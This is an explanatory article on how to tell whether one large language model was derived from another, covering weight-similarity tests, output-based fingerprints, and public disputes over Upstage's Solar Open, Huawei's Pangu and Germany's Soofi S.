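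This test works on models with different dimensions and makes no assumptions about training, but its output is no longer proven to be a valid p-value, so Zhu and colleagues checked it by experiment. Its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 on the 141 independent pairs and were practically zero on the related pairs.

The second test also works on single layers. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers and the pruned Llama 3.2-3B has 28. Matching their layers shows that Meta dropped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29, at intervals of six. Within the first layer, Meta cut the hidden units from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units it kept came from across the whole layer.

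Some models reuse only parts of another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which combines attention with a different mechanism, includes some layers taken from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' first layers one weight matrix at a time, using the faster version of the first test. One attention matrix gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but two of the matrices in the block of hidden units gave 0.52 and 0.72, a difference that a single result for the whole model would not have shown.

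For older designs such as GPT-2, whose units have only one list of input weights, the researchers train a Llama-style block to imitate the original block, then test the new block. The test gave a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor.

### Other weight fingerprints

Most other methods produce a similarity score instead of a p-value. The score can be interpreted only by comparing it with scores for pairs of models whose history is known, so the gap between related and unrelated pairs matters more than the score itself.

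HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together within each model and measures the cosine similarity of the products. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) first matches up the corresponding parts of two models, then applies centered kernel alignment, which measures how similar the rows of a matrix are to one another in each model and checks whether the two patterns agree. AWM classified all of its 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly, taking less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. However, finding no errors in 90 unrelated pairs is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3 percent.

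*REEF* applies centered kernel alignment to the models' internal activity instead of their weights. The tester runs both models on the same texts and compares the intermediate vectors they produce. This works for models of different shapes, but similar activity is less direct evidence of copying than similar weights, because independent models can learn to represent the same text in similar ways. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested a basic form of this comparison, though not REEF itself, on a benchmark of small GPT-2-style models. The comparison ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 86 percent of the time, while the paper's own weight-based method did so every time.

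Thakur and Khoury's method, the centered residual signature, starts from the fact that each block of a model adds its output to its input. Multiplying a block's output matrix by its input matrix gives a square matrix *M*, which summarizes how the block changes a vector. They split it into two parts:

*M* = *c* × *I* + *E*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and *c* is the average of the numbers on *M*'s diagonal. Training produces a sizeable *c* × *I* part in every model, so it is useless for tracing descent. When the researchers tried to identify related models by its strength alone, they did worse than chance. They therefore discard it and compare only the remainders *E*, block by block, using cosine similarity. In the small GPT-2-style models, removing *c* × *I* reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

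Among public models, related pairs scored far higher than independent ones. Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 with its own chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna and 0.336 with Code Llama, while none of seven independent models with matching dimensions scored above 0.0004. Thakur and Khoury calculate a p-value much as Zhu and colleagues do, but they use independent models instead of shuffled copies, so with only seven the p-value can't fall below 1/8, or 0.125. Enlarging the comparison group is hard because few independent models have exactly the right dimensions, whereas Zhu and colleagues can make any number of shuffled copies from a single model.

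Chen and colleagues' main fingerprint, which they call Trace, is much coarser. For each layer it computes the overall size of a weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This gives a profile of sizes from the first layer to the last, and the score is the correlation between two models' profiles, averaged over seven types of matrix. Chen and colleagues also ran HuRef and AWM on the same models. The table gives the range of scores from each study:

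| Method | What it compares | Independent pairs | Pairs with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | −0.10 to 0.38 | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| AWM | Patterns of similarity within attention weights | 0.000 to 0.008 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Trace | Overall size of the weights, layer by layer | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| Centered residual signature (Llama 2 only) | Block products without their common part | At most 0.0004 | 0.336 to 0.996 |

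The first three rows cover 27 independent pairs and 20 pairs with shared weights. All three methods separate the two groups completely, but AWM leaves the widest gap. HuRef's highest score for an independent pair was 0.38, for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model. AWM scored the same pair 0.008.

Chen and colleagues instead designed Trace to recognize models from the same series, even if they differ in size and were pretrained separately. Ten such pairs, including Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 0.65, compared with 0.31 for models from different developers. A middling score may therefore reflect a shared training recipe without any shared weights. Such scores are also fragile. When the researchers added a little random noise to the weights, the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma fell from 0.62 to 0.03, while pairs with shared weights stayed above 0.99.

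One of the ten pairs may not belong in that group. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, had an AWM score of 0.67, while none of the other nine pairs scored above 0.09. Separate pretraining runs would be unlikely to produce such a high score. The score would make sense if Mistral had built Mixtral by copying and extending the weights of Mistral 7B.

### Fine-tuned, pruned and quantized models

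Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects any of these scores. After Thakur and Khoury trained small GPT-2-style models for one more pass through their data, the models scored 0.980 against the originals. The 20 related pairs that Chen and colleagues tested include models produced by supervised fine-tuning and by several kinds of reinforcement learning, and none scored below 0.996 on any of the three methods in the table. Lengthy continued pretraining can reduce the resemblance, as in Code Llama's score of 0.336, but that is still more than 800 times the highest score for an independent model.

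A developer can prune a model by setting individual weights to zero, which keeps the model's shape, so the weight fingerprints still apply. After Thakur and Khoury removed between 30 and 70 percent of the weights from their GPT-2-style models, the average score was 0.937 and the lowest 0.855. In even smaller networks that were not language models, removing 85 percent lowered the score to 0.58, compared with a maximum of 0.20 for unrelated networks. A developer can also remove whole units or layers, as Meta did for Llama 3.2-3B. The centered residual signature then no longer applies because the dimensions differ, but Zhu and colleagues' second test does. It matched all 32 layers of Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B, a narrower model pruned from Llama 2, to the Llama 2 layers they came from.

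Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes up less memory. Rounding to 8 or 6 bits left Thakur and Khoury's scores at 0.999. Chen and colleagues rounded Qwen2.5-7B to 8 and then to 4 bits, and its Trace score stayed at 1.000 both times.

A second measure from Chen and colleagues is much more sensitive to such changes. It compares the main directions in which each matrix stretches its input and focuses on those that agree least. When they increased the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1-8B from 5,200 examples to 52,000, the score fell from 0.976 to 0.889. But a lower score does not necessarily mean more training, since rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, which involves no training, lowered its score to 0.357.

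### Why distillation escapes weight tests

If a developer distills a model into a student with randomly initialized weights, the teacher influences the student's outputs, but the student's initialization still determines which unit performs which function. The two models' weights are then as unrelated as those of any two independently trained models.

Thakur and Khoury tested this with students that they trained from scratch to imitate their small GPT-2-style models. The students scored 0.002 on average against their teachers, and independent models scored 0.003. However, the students did not imitate their teachers very closely. They chose the same most likely next token 79 percent of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a student copies its teacher closely, although there is no obvious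 way for closer imitation to transfer the arrangement of the hidden units.

Many models described as distilled did not start from random weights. DistilGPT2 is a smaller version of GPT-2, and Zhu and colleagues' second test gave the pair a value of about 10⁻⁶³, which implies that DistilGPT2's developers reused some of GPT-2's weights. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, but started it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues compared the distilled model with the Alibaba model and obtained a Trace score of 0.999. A weight test can thus identify the model that supplied the starting weights, but not a teacher that supplied only training text.

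## Public disputes over models said to be trained from scratch

Anyone can download two open-weight models and measure how similar they are, but the result is easy to misread. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, publicly accused another startup, Upstage, of entering a modified Chinese model in a government programme for home-grown AI. Ko apologized within two days, after other researchers criticized the similarity measurement behind the accusation and Upstage showed its training records.

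### The accusation against Solar Open

Upstage had unveiled the model, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. Ko claimed it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from Zhipu. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found that some of the two models' layer-norm weights were 96.8 percent similar. If Ko was right, Upstage had broken the programme's rule that entrants must train their models from scratch.

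Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air have similar designs. Solar Open has 102.6 billion parameters in 48 layers, GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion in 46, and both have a width of 4,096. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says the team chose a configuration close to the "proven designs" of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sending each token to 8 of 128 experts. Solar Open also differs from GLM in several ways, including its larger vocabulary and its use of experts in every layer, whereas GLM-4.5 begins with ordinary layers. Since developers often copy published designs, the resemblance was weak evidence of copied weights.

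Layer-norm weights are a small and unusual part of a model. Before each main step in a layer, the model rescales the token's vector to a standard size, then multiplies each number in the vector by a separate learned weight. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air each have 4,096 of these weights at each of these steps. The weights typically start at 1, and most are still positive after training.

### Why lists of positive numbers score high

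Ko measured similarity by cosine, which is close to 0 for unrelated lists if their numbers average about zero, as those in most weight matrices do. Layer-norm weights don't. Take these two lists:

A = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)

B = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

The patterns in A and B are unrelated, since B is high in one of the two places where A is high and low in the other. Their cosine is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. The sum is 4.00 and each length is √4.04, so the cosine is 4.00 / 4.04, or about 0.99.

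The high score comes entirely from the average of 1 that both lists share. Subtracting that average leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The cosine of two lists after subtracting each one's average is called the centered, or Pearson, correlation, and here it is 0 because the products of their matching entries add up to 0.

For long lists of mostly positive numbers with unrelated patterns, the ordinary cosine is approximately

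cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + *v*₁²) × (1 + *v*₂²))

where *v* is the spread of a list (its standard deviation) divided by its average. If both lists have a spread of 10 percent, the cosine is 0.99. Even with a spread of 23 percent, it is still 0.95. A high cosine between two models' layer-norm weights may therefore show only that each model's weights lie fairly close to their own average.

### The accuser's re-analysis

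Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a correction on GitHub, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the similarity in the original accusation as 0.99. It adds comparisons with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model that also has a width of 4,096.

| Pair | Known relation | Cosine | Centered correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
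| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The cosine of 0.95 between Solar Open and GLM is an average over 47 layers, while the cosine of around 0.99 between Phi and GLM may come from the best-matching layer, so the two are not strictly comparable. The Phi result still shows that independent models can reach the score on which the accusation was based.

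The centered correlations suggest that Solar Open is an independent model. A correlation of 0.01 is well within the range of chance for lists of 4,096 numbers. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied the weights, each layer should have resembled its counterpart much more than GLM's other layers, but the centered correlation averaged 0.013 for matching layers and 0.011 for mismatched ones.

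INTELLECT-3, a fine-tune, has a correlation of 1.00 by this measure. That would mean little if its developer, Prime Intellect, had frozen the layer-norm weights during training, so Sionic AI checked whether they had changed. Over 90 percent of the weights had changed in the first three layers, though by tiny amounts, and under 10 percent had changed in most later layers. The correlation was therefore 1.00 even though training had changed some of the weights.

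Sionic AI concluded that layer-norm weights alone can't establish whether one model descends from another, and recommended broader methods such as HuRef and REEF. This is a cautious reading of its results, because if INTELLECT-3 is typical of fine-tunes, a correlation of 0.01 is strong evidence against the original claim that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM.

A correlation near zero would be weaker evidence against a disguised copy, because a developer could reorder the 4,096 positions throughout a model without changing its output, and the correlation would fall to around zero. But reordering alone would not change the average of the weights, which is 0.3 to 0.4 in Solar Open and about 1.0 in GLM. To hide the copying, the developer would also have had to rescale the weights and compensate elsewhere in the model.

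### What Upstage showed

Upstage held a public verification meeting in Seoul on 2 January. DigitalToday, a South Korean news site, reports that about 70 people from industry and government attended and some 2,000 watched online. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training.

According to KoreaTechDesk, Solar Open's training logs showed a high initial loss that fell gradually over three months, while the model's scores on a knowledge test rose. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with random weights does little better than picking tokens at random, which gives a loss of about 12.2 with Solar Open's vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. A copy of GLM should have started with a far lower loss, unless a new tokenizer had disrupted its predictions.

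The scale of the claimed run is also plausible. *Solar Open Technical Report* describes a plan to train on about 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips. With 12 billion active parameters, this takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 17 percent of what the chips could perform in 90 days at their peak speed of around 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. This shows that Upstage could have pretrained the model, but not that it did. The logs are more direct evidence, but they came from the accused company.

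Kim also argued that the tokenizers were too different for Upstage to have copied GLM's. Solar Open's has about 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41 percent of Solar Open's vocabulary, while Kim said tokenizers in the same family usually overlap by more than 70 percent. Measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is 53 percent. A different tokenizer is evidence against a light fine-tune but not against long continued pretraining.

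Layer-norm weights make up only about 0.0004 percent of Solar Open, so the accusation was based on a very small part of the model. Kim said the 0.0004 percent figure showed that the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. But Ko had not compared the other weights, so the figure is no evidence that they differ.

Ko deleted the original report but at first maintained a narrower claim. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Ko accused Upstage of using most of GLM's training code without credit. Upstage replied that Zhipu had never published that code. Upstage acknowledged using parts of an open-source codebase for running the model, and had corrected the licence notice.

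Ko then apologized for publishing the accusation without checking the evidence more rigorously. In a statement quoted in Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, Ko accepted that the cosine similarity of layer values could not show whether two models share weights.

### The South Korean from-scratch rule

The programme behind the dispute aims to reduce South Korea's dependence on foreign AI. In August 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI, to share a budget of 200 billion won (The Asia Business Daily, *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*). The target was 95 percent of the performance of leading global models. Under the ministry's guidance, each team had to carry out every step itself, from design to pretraining, and a fine-tune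 of an overseas model did not qualify (DigitalToday, *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*).

The ministry announced its first rulings on 15 January 2026, after ten outside experts reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) gives the ministry's definition of independence. A team must train its model from start to finish with its own architecture, data and methods, although it may use open-source tools. It must also control the model without restrictions from outside licences, and credit the open-source work it uses.

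The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud because its encoders, the components that turn video and audio into numbers the language model can process, came from an existing open model, reportedly Alibaba's Qwen. According to The Asia Business Daily, only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. After the evaluation was over, Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system, but it accepted the decision.

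Naver had disclosed the borrowed weights in its technical report, so nobody needed a statistical test to discover them. A comparison limited to the language model would have missed them. To detect undisclosed reuse of this kind, an auditor would have to compare each component separately, as Zhu and colleagues did when they found layers from Mistral 7B in another model.

The ministry's explanations left the rule unclear. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an existing open model should have completely reset its weights and trained it again on its own data. But in the briefing transcript published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry called external encoders a common approach and objected that Naver had kept the weights frozen. A team that continued training a borrowed encoder would fail the first standard but might pass the second.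 The ministry promised more specific criteria for later rounds, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

Upstage and SK Telecom both passed. The ministry found that they had designed and trained their own models. It also found that criticism of how they credited others' work raised ethical questions but did not justify disqualifying them. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that both teams and LG also passed the second round in August.

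Experts disagreed about the focus on weights trained from scratch. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently. By that standard, a permissively licensed encoder might be acceptable even if its weights came from abroad. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defended the ruling, saying that the government wants to use the models in critical infrastructure and should avoid technological dependence.

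### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Six months before the Upstage dispute, a similar accusation against Huawei ended without a clear resolution. In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to create a mixture of experts.

HonestAGI measured the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which gave each model a profile from its first layer to its last. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927. Chen and colleagues' Trace measures something similar, because the standard deviation of weights that average zero is proportional to their overall size. HonestAGI's score falls between Trace's scores for independent pairs and its scores for pairs with shared weights, but the methods differ in detail, so the scores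 are not directly comparable.

Correlation removes the average of each profile but not a trend that both profiles share. If attention weights in many models tend to grow from the early layers to the late ones, the profiles of independent models will correlate strongly. Critics on GitHub replied that HonestAGI's method also gave scores above 0.8 for models from different companies. If they are right, a score of 0.927 is much less striking.

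Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim. In a statement reported by Reuters, the lab said that Pangu was not based on further training of another company's model and was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had complied with the licences. Unlike Upstage, it did not support its denial with training logs or checkpoints.

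Comparing the attention weights directly would be more informative than comparing their standard deviations. Upcycling usually copies these matrices unchanged, so if one model was upcycled from the other, their individual weights should still correspond unless later training was very long. Both models are open-weight, so outsiders can make this comparison.

### Soofi S and the Nemotron recipe

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, a publicly funded model for German and English. Critics complained that it copied the recipe of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Much of what they objected to is undisputed, because the developers describe it themselves. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) reports that they adopted Nvidia's architecture without modification and also used its tokenizer. By their figures, roughly four fifths of the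 text they assembled for the first training phase came from Nvidia's published datasets.

The team gives a different account of the weights. It reports training the model on about 27 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using 253,000 B200 GPU-hours. Training 3.2 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes about 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of what the chips could have performed in that time. As with Solar Open, the reported hardware was enough for full pretraining. The team also published its training logs.

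Soofi S uses the same architecture as Nemotron, so existing software could run it efficiently from the day of release, and the team could measure the effect of its own data. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher than Nemotron on the combined German tests and 0.6 points higher on the English ones.

The complaint is therefore about originality, which evidence about weights can't settle. Comparing the weights could only test the separate claim that the team trained its own model. That comparison would be straightforward because the architectures match, but no independent one appears to have been published. Soofi S would meet the South Korean requirement for newly initialized weights if the team's account is correct, but it might not meet the requirement for a self-developed architecture and data.

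Because the team had published the training data, outsiders could also check it directly. Soon after the release, they found reworded questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in one of the datasets. The team confirmed the error and withdrew its GPQA results. The problem had not been visible in the training records. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the model's score had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during training without any suspicious jump.

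### Controls and baselines

Ko could have found the flaw in the original measurement without testing any other model, by shuffling the 4,096 layer-norm weights in one layer of GLM. Shuffling would destroy any correspondence with Solar Open, but by the formula above, the cosine would stay at about 0.95. A score that hardly changes after shuffling can't be evidence that particular weights match. Zhu and colleagues' test uses the same principle, and Sionic AI cites a later check of its analysis that included a shuffle test.

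Comparisons with independent models catch problems that shuffling can miss. For example, shuffling the layers in HonestAGI's profiles would remove any trend from early to late layers and lower the correlation, so 0.927 would look exceptional even if independent models often share that trend. The comparison models should also resemble the accused model in size and design. Sionic AI used only one, Phi, which was enough to show that a high cosine doesn't prove that one model was derived from another, but not enough to establish how often independent models reach a given score.

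To interpret a low similarity score, investigators need to compare it with the score of a known descendant of the alleged parent model, one that had about as much further training as the accusation alleges. INTELLECT-3 was a suitable comparison for the claim that Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, but it would not suit a claim of continued pretraining on trillions of tokens, which could weaken the resemblance far more, as longer training did for Code Llama.

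Accusers can also mislead themselves by reporting only the most similar layer. The average cosine similarity between Solar Open and GLM was 0.95, but the most similar of the 47 layers reached 0.99. A fair comparison would also use the most similar layer for the control models, or choose the layers and the measure before looking at the results.

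## Comparing outputs: tests that need only an API

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, but they can compare its answers to prompts with those of a suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so a fine-tune should often answer as its parent does. Researchers have compared which next token two models choose, which of several fixed options they pick, how their responses shift when a few words of a prompt change, and how often they use particular words. Similarities in these tests are indirect evidence of shared weights, because independent models can also behave alike.

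### Agreement on the next token

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares two models by sending both the same incomplete sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and recording only the first token each model adds. The test avoids sentences with predictable endings, since almost any model would continue "To be or not to" with "be". If an API picks tokens at random, the tester can repeat a prompt and take the most frequent answer. The agreement rate is the share of prompts on which both models choose the same token.

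No fixed agreement rate proves descent, so the test also needs control models. These should resemble the candidate parent in purpose and ability but be unrelated to the suspect. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the candidate parent no more often than with that control.

Suppose, for illustration, that a suspect agrees with its candidate parent on 62 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48 percent. A z-test divides the difference by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

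z = (0.62 − 0.48) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 6.3

Here 0.55 is the average of the two rates. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in the candidate's favour would arise about once in 6 billion tests.

The candidate has to beat every control, and the Holm–Bonferroni method adjusts the cut-offs for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The candidate in the example passes all ten comparisons, because the other controls agree with the suspect even less often and so give smaller p-values.

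A positive result means that the suspect resembles the candidate more than it resembles any of the controls. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Zhu and colleagues' test with shuffled weights, which rejects independence itself. Adding prompts doesn't strengthen the conclusion, because it only makes smaller leads significant. By the formula above, a lead of about 3.7 percentage points over the closest control is significant with 1,000 prompts, and 2.1 points with 3,000. Similar training data could easily produce leads that small.

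Nikolić and colleagues observed this effect in a collection of models with under 1 billion parameters. When they raised the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000, recall, the share of true descendants that the test found, rose from 56 to 77 percent. But precision, the share of its positive results that were correct, fell from 95 to 92 percent.

Across two collections with over 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the test had to pick a suspect model's parent from all the pretrained models in the collection. With 3,000 prompts, it reached a precision of 90 to 95 percent and a recall of 80 to 90 percent. When the researchers instead named one candidate parent, precision came close to 100 percent. However, they drew the false candidates at random, so few would have closely resembled the suspect. In a real dispute, the accuser usually picks a candidate because it resembles the suspect.

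The test needs fewer queries if the prompts are chosen to make the known models disagree. The researchers drew 64 random prompts at a time and kept the one that produced the most disagreement. This lowered agreement between the two most similar pretrained models from 64 to 16 percent, and 500 such prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones.

### Responses to small changes in a prompt

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present ZeroPrint, a method first released in October 2025 that measures how a model's answer changes when its prompt changes slightly. They argue that the many functions that produce a model's output compress information about its weights, and that the output's sensitivity to the input preserves more of that information. For a single simplified unit, they show that this sensitivity carries at least four times as much information about the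 weight as the output does. The calculation uses an approximation and doesn't cover a whole language model, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

With full access to a model, a tester could calculate this sensitivity, or gradient, directly. ZeroPrint estimates it from text, a technique known as zeroth-order estimation. It starts with two pieces of unfinished code and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. A separate embedding model then turns every prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Finally, ZeroPrint looks for a matrix *J* that relates the changes in the prompts to the changes in the answers:

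change in answer ≈ *J* × change in prompt

This matrix, averaged over the two pieces of code, is the model's fingerprint. The score for two models is the correlation between their matrices.

The estimate is rough because *J* has about 590,000 entries and the method fits it to only four variants of each prompt. Shao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.720, meaning a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 72 percent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC rose to 0.778 with 14 variants per prompt and dropped to 0.607 when they sent each prompt only once.

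### Questions that a model gets wrong

Multiple-choice questions remove much of the variation in wording, because two models can phrase an answer differently and still choose the same option. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses questions that the candidate parent answers incorrectly. Capable models often agree on the right answer, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of a connection. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars reconstruct a text's ancestry from the variants that copies share.

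To build a fingerprint, the researchers start with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects. They put each question to the candidate parent several times, rotating the options so that each one appears under every letter. They keep a question only if the parent gives the same wrong answer in more than half of the rotations and an unrelated model usually doesn't. They then select 40 of the remaining questions, favouring those on which the parent has a clear preference and the unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. With four rotations each, this gives 160 answers to compare.

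Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the same option as its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched Qwen2.5-7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10, and 10 is about what random guessing among four options would give.

The main experiment used 56 public models from seven lineages, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. Stemma had an AUC of 0.967 on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it found 87.8 percent of the related pairs.

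The distilled models in this experiment started from the weights of the family the researchers assigned them to. They therefore test whether Stemma can still identify the source of the weights after distillation, but not whether it would wrongly link a teacher to a student that started from random weights.

Stemma needs only text from the suspect model, but it also needs the candidate parent's scores for each option. An outsider can therefore use it to test whether a closed model descends from an open-weight one. If both models are closed and their APIs return only text, the outsider can't build the fingerprint as Zhang and colleagues describe it.

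### Prompts made for one model

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead generates prompts that each expose a particular model's slight preference for one of two chosen words. If a suspect model shares far more of these preferences than unrelated models do, it probably descends from that model.

The evaluation tested five base models of up to 8 billion parameters against 463 post-trained and 230 quantized models. Using only text from the suspect models, the method found between 81 and 98 percent of descendants, depending on the base model and the type of change, with false positive rates of at most 1.5 percent. Most of the post-trained descendants it missed had lost much of their general ability. The missed descendants of Mistral 7B, for example, scored around 20 percent lower than their parent on standard benchmarks.

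Text-only testing takes many queries, because the tester has to estimate the model's preference on each prompt from repeated answers. With 300 prompts and 100 samples of each, a test needs 30,000 responses. If the API returns token probabilities, the test needs only 300, one per prompt.

### How output tests compare with weight tests

The studies above used different models and kinds of modification, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark, LeaFBench, and tested eight fingerprinting methods on it. The benchmark contains 149 versions of seven base models, produced by 13 techniques including fine-tuning, merging and adding system prompts. According to *Reading Between the Lines*, methods that used only outputs were much less reliable than methods that read the weights directly, which were nearly perfect.

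*Reading Between the Lines* also gives its own figures for the same benchmark. REEF, which compares the models' internal activity, had an AUC of 0.896 and found 63.4 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent, or one false accusation per 100 unrelated pairs. At that rate, ZeroPrint found 36.6 percent and the four older output methods found between 23 and 33 percent, so even the best of these output methods missed almost two thirds of related pairs. REEF doesn't read the weights themselves, so the gap between output tests and the best weight tests is probably larger than these figures suggest.

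A newer method narrows the gap by using probabilities instead of wording. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, collect a suspect model's answers and run them through the candidate parent, whose weights they have. They record the probability the parent assigns to each token, then do the same with three reference models. A small neural network then estimates whether the pattern fits the parent better than the references.

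This helps because most APIs choose tokens partly at random. Two answers from the same model can differ in almost every sentence, yet the parent may assign them similar probabilities. Comparing two texts directly is least reliable for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, because one different word near the start can change everything that follows.

Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 82 to 96 percent for their method on six source models, compared with 73 to 89 percent for HuRef, which compares products of weight matrices. These figures seem to show that outputs are better evidence than weights, but they depend on where the researchers set the cut-off, which was halfway between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs. On Llama 3.1-8B, HuRef's accuracy was only 73 percent, even though a cut-off that allowed 3 percent false positives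 would have found 90 percent of the descendants. The table gives the share of descendants found at that false positive rate:

| Source model | HuRef (weights) | Yang and colleagues' method (outputs) | ZeroPrint (outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92% | 93% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 89% | 41% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 90% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 90% | 54% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 100% | 43% |
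| Mistral 7B | 89% | 87% | 52% |

By this measure, the new method comes close to HuRef on four models, beats it on Qwen2.5-7B and does much worse on Llama 3.1-8B. HuRef does worse here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where it separated all related pairs from unrelated ones. On three of the six source models, HuRef and two other methods with access to the suspect's internals found exactly the same share of descendants, perhaps because all three missed the same few suspects.

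Output tests are also likely to miss a model's descent from an older one if it has had long additional training. For example, Zhu and colleagues did not detect Code Llama's descent from Llama 2 when they compared next-token probabilities. An output test that finds no link to an older model is therefore weak evidence that a company pretrained a new one.

### Why independent models can sound alike

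Models trained on similar text often make similar predictions. Among the pretrained models that Nikolić and colleagues compared, the average pair agreed on 33 percent of next tokens. But the large version of GPT-2 agreed on 64 percent with both the medium version, which OpenAI trained separately, and a GPT-2-style model trained with Nvidia's Megatron software. That is higher than the 62 percent in the example above, where the suspect passed the test easily.

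A shared tokenizer can increase the agreement between two models' outputs. Suppose two models continue a sentence with "manuscripts", but one tokenizer stores the word as a single token and the other splits it into "manus" and "cripts". A test that compares only the first token will record a disagreement. If the candidate parent has the same tokenizer as the suspect and the controls don't, the candidate gains an advantage unrelated to its weights. Hu and colleagues checked for this by repeating their test on two base models, using only words that both tokenizers store as single tokens. The results remained strong, so tokenizer differences do not explain their method's success.

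Distillation creates a more direct resemblance, and it passes on word frequencies especially easily. The blog post *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) describes a tool by Sam Paech, who maintains the benchmark EQ-Bench. The tool analyses each model's creative writing for "slop", the words and phrases that the model overuses. A bioinformatics program then builds a family tree that places models with similar slop close together.

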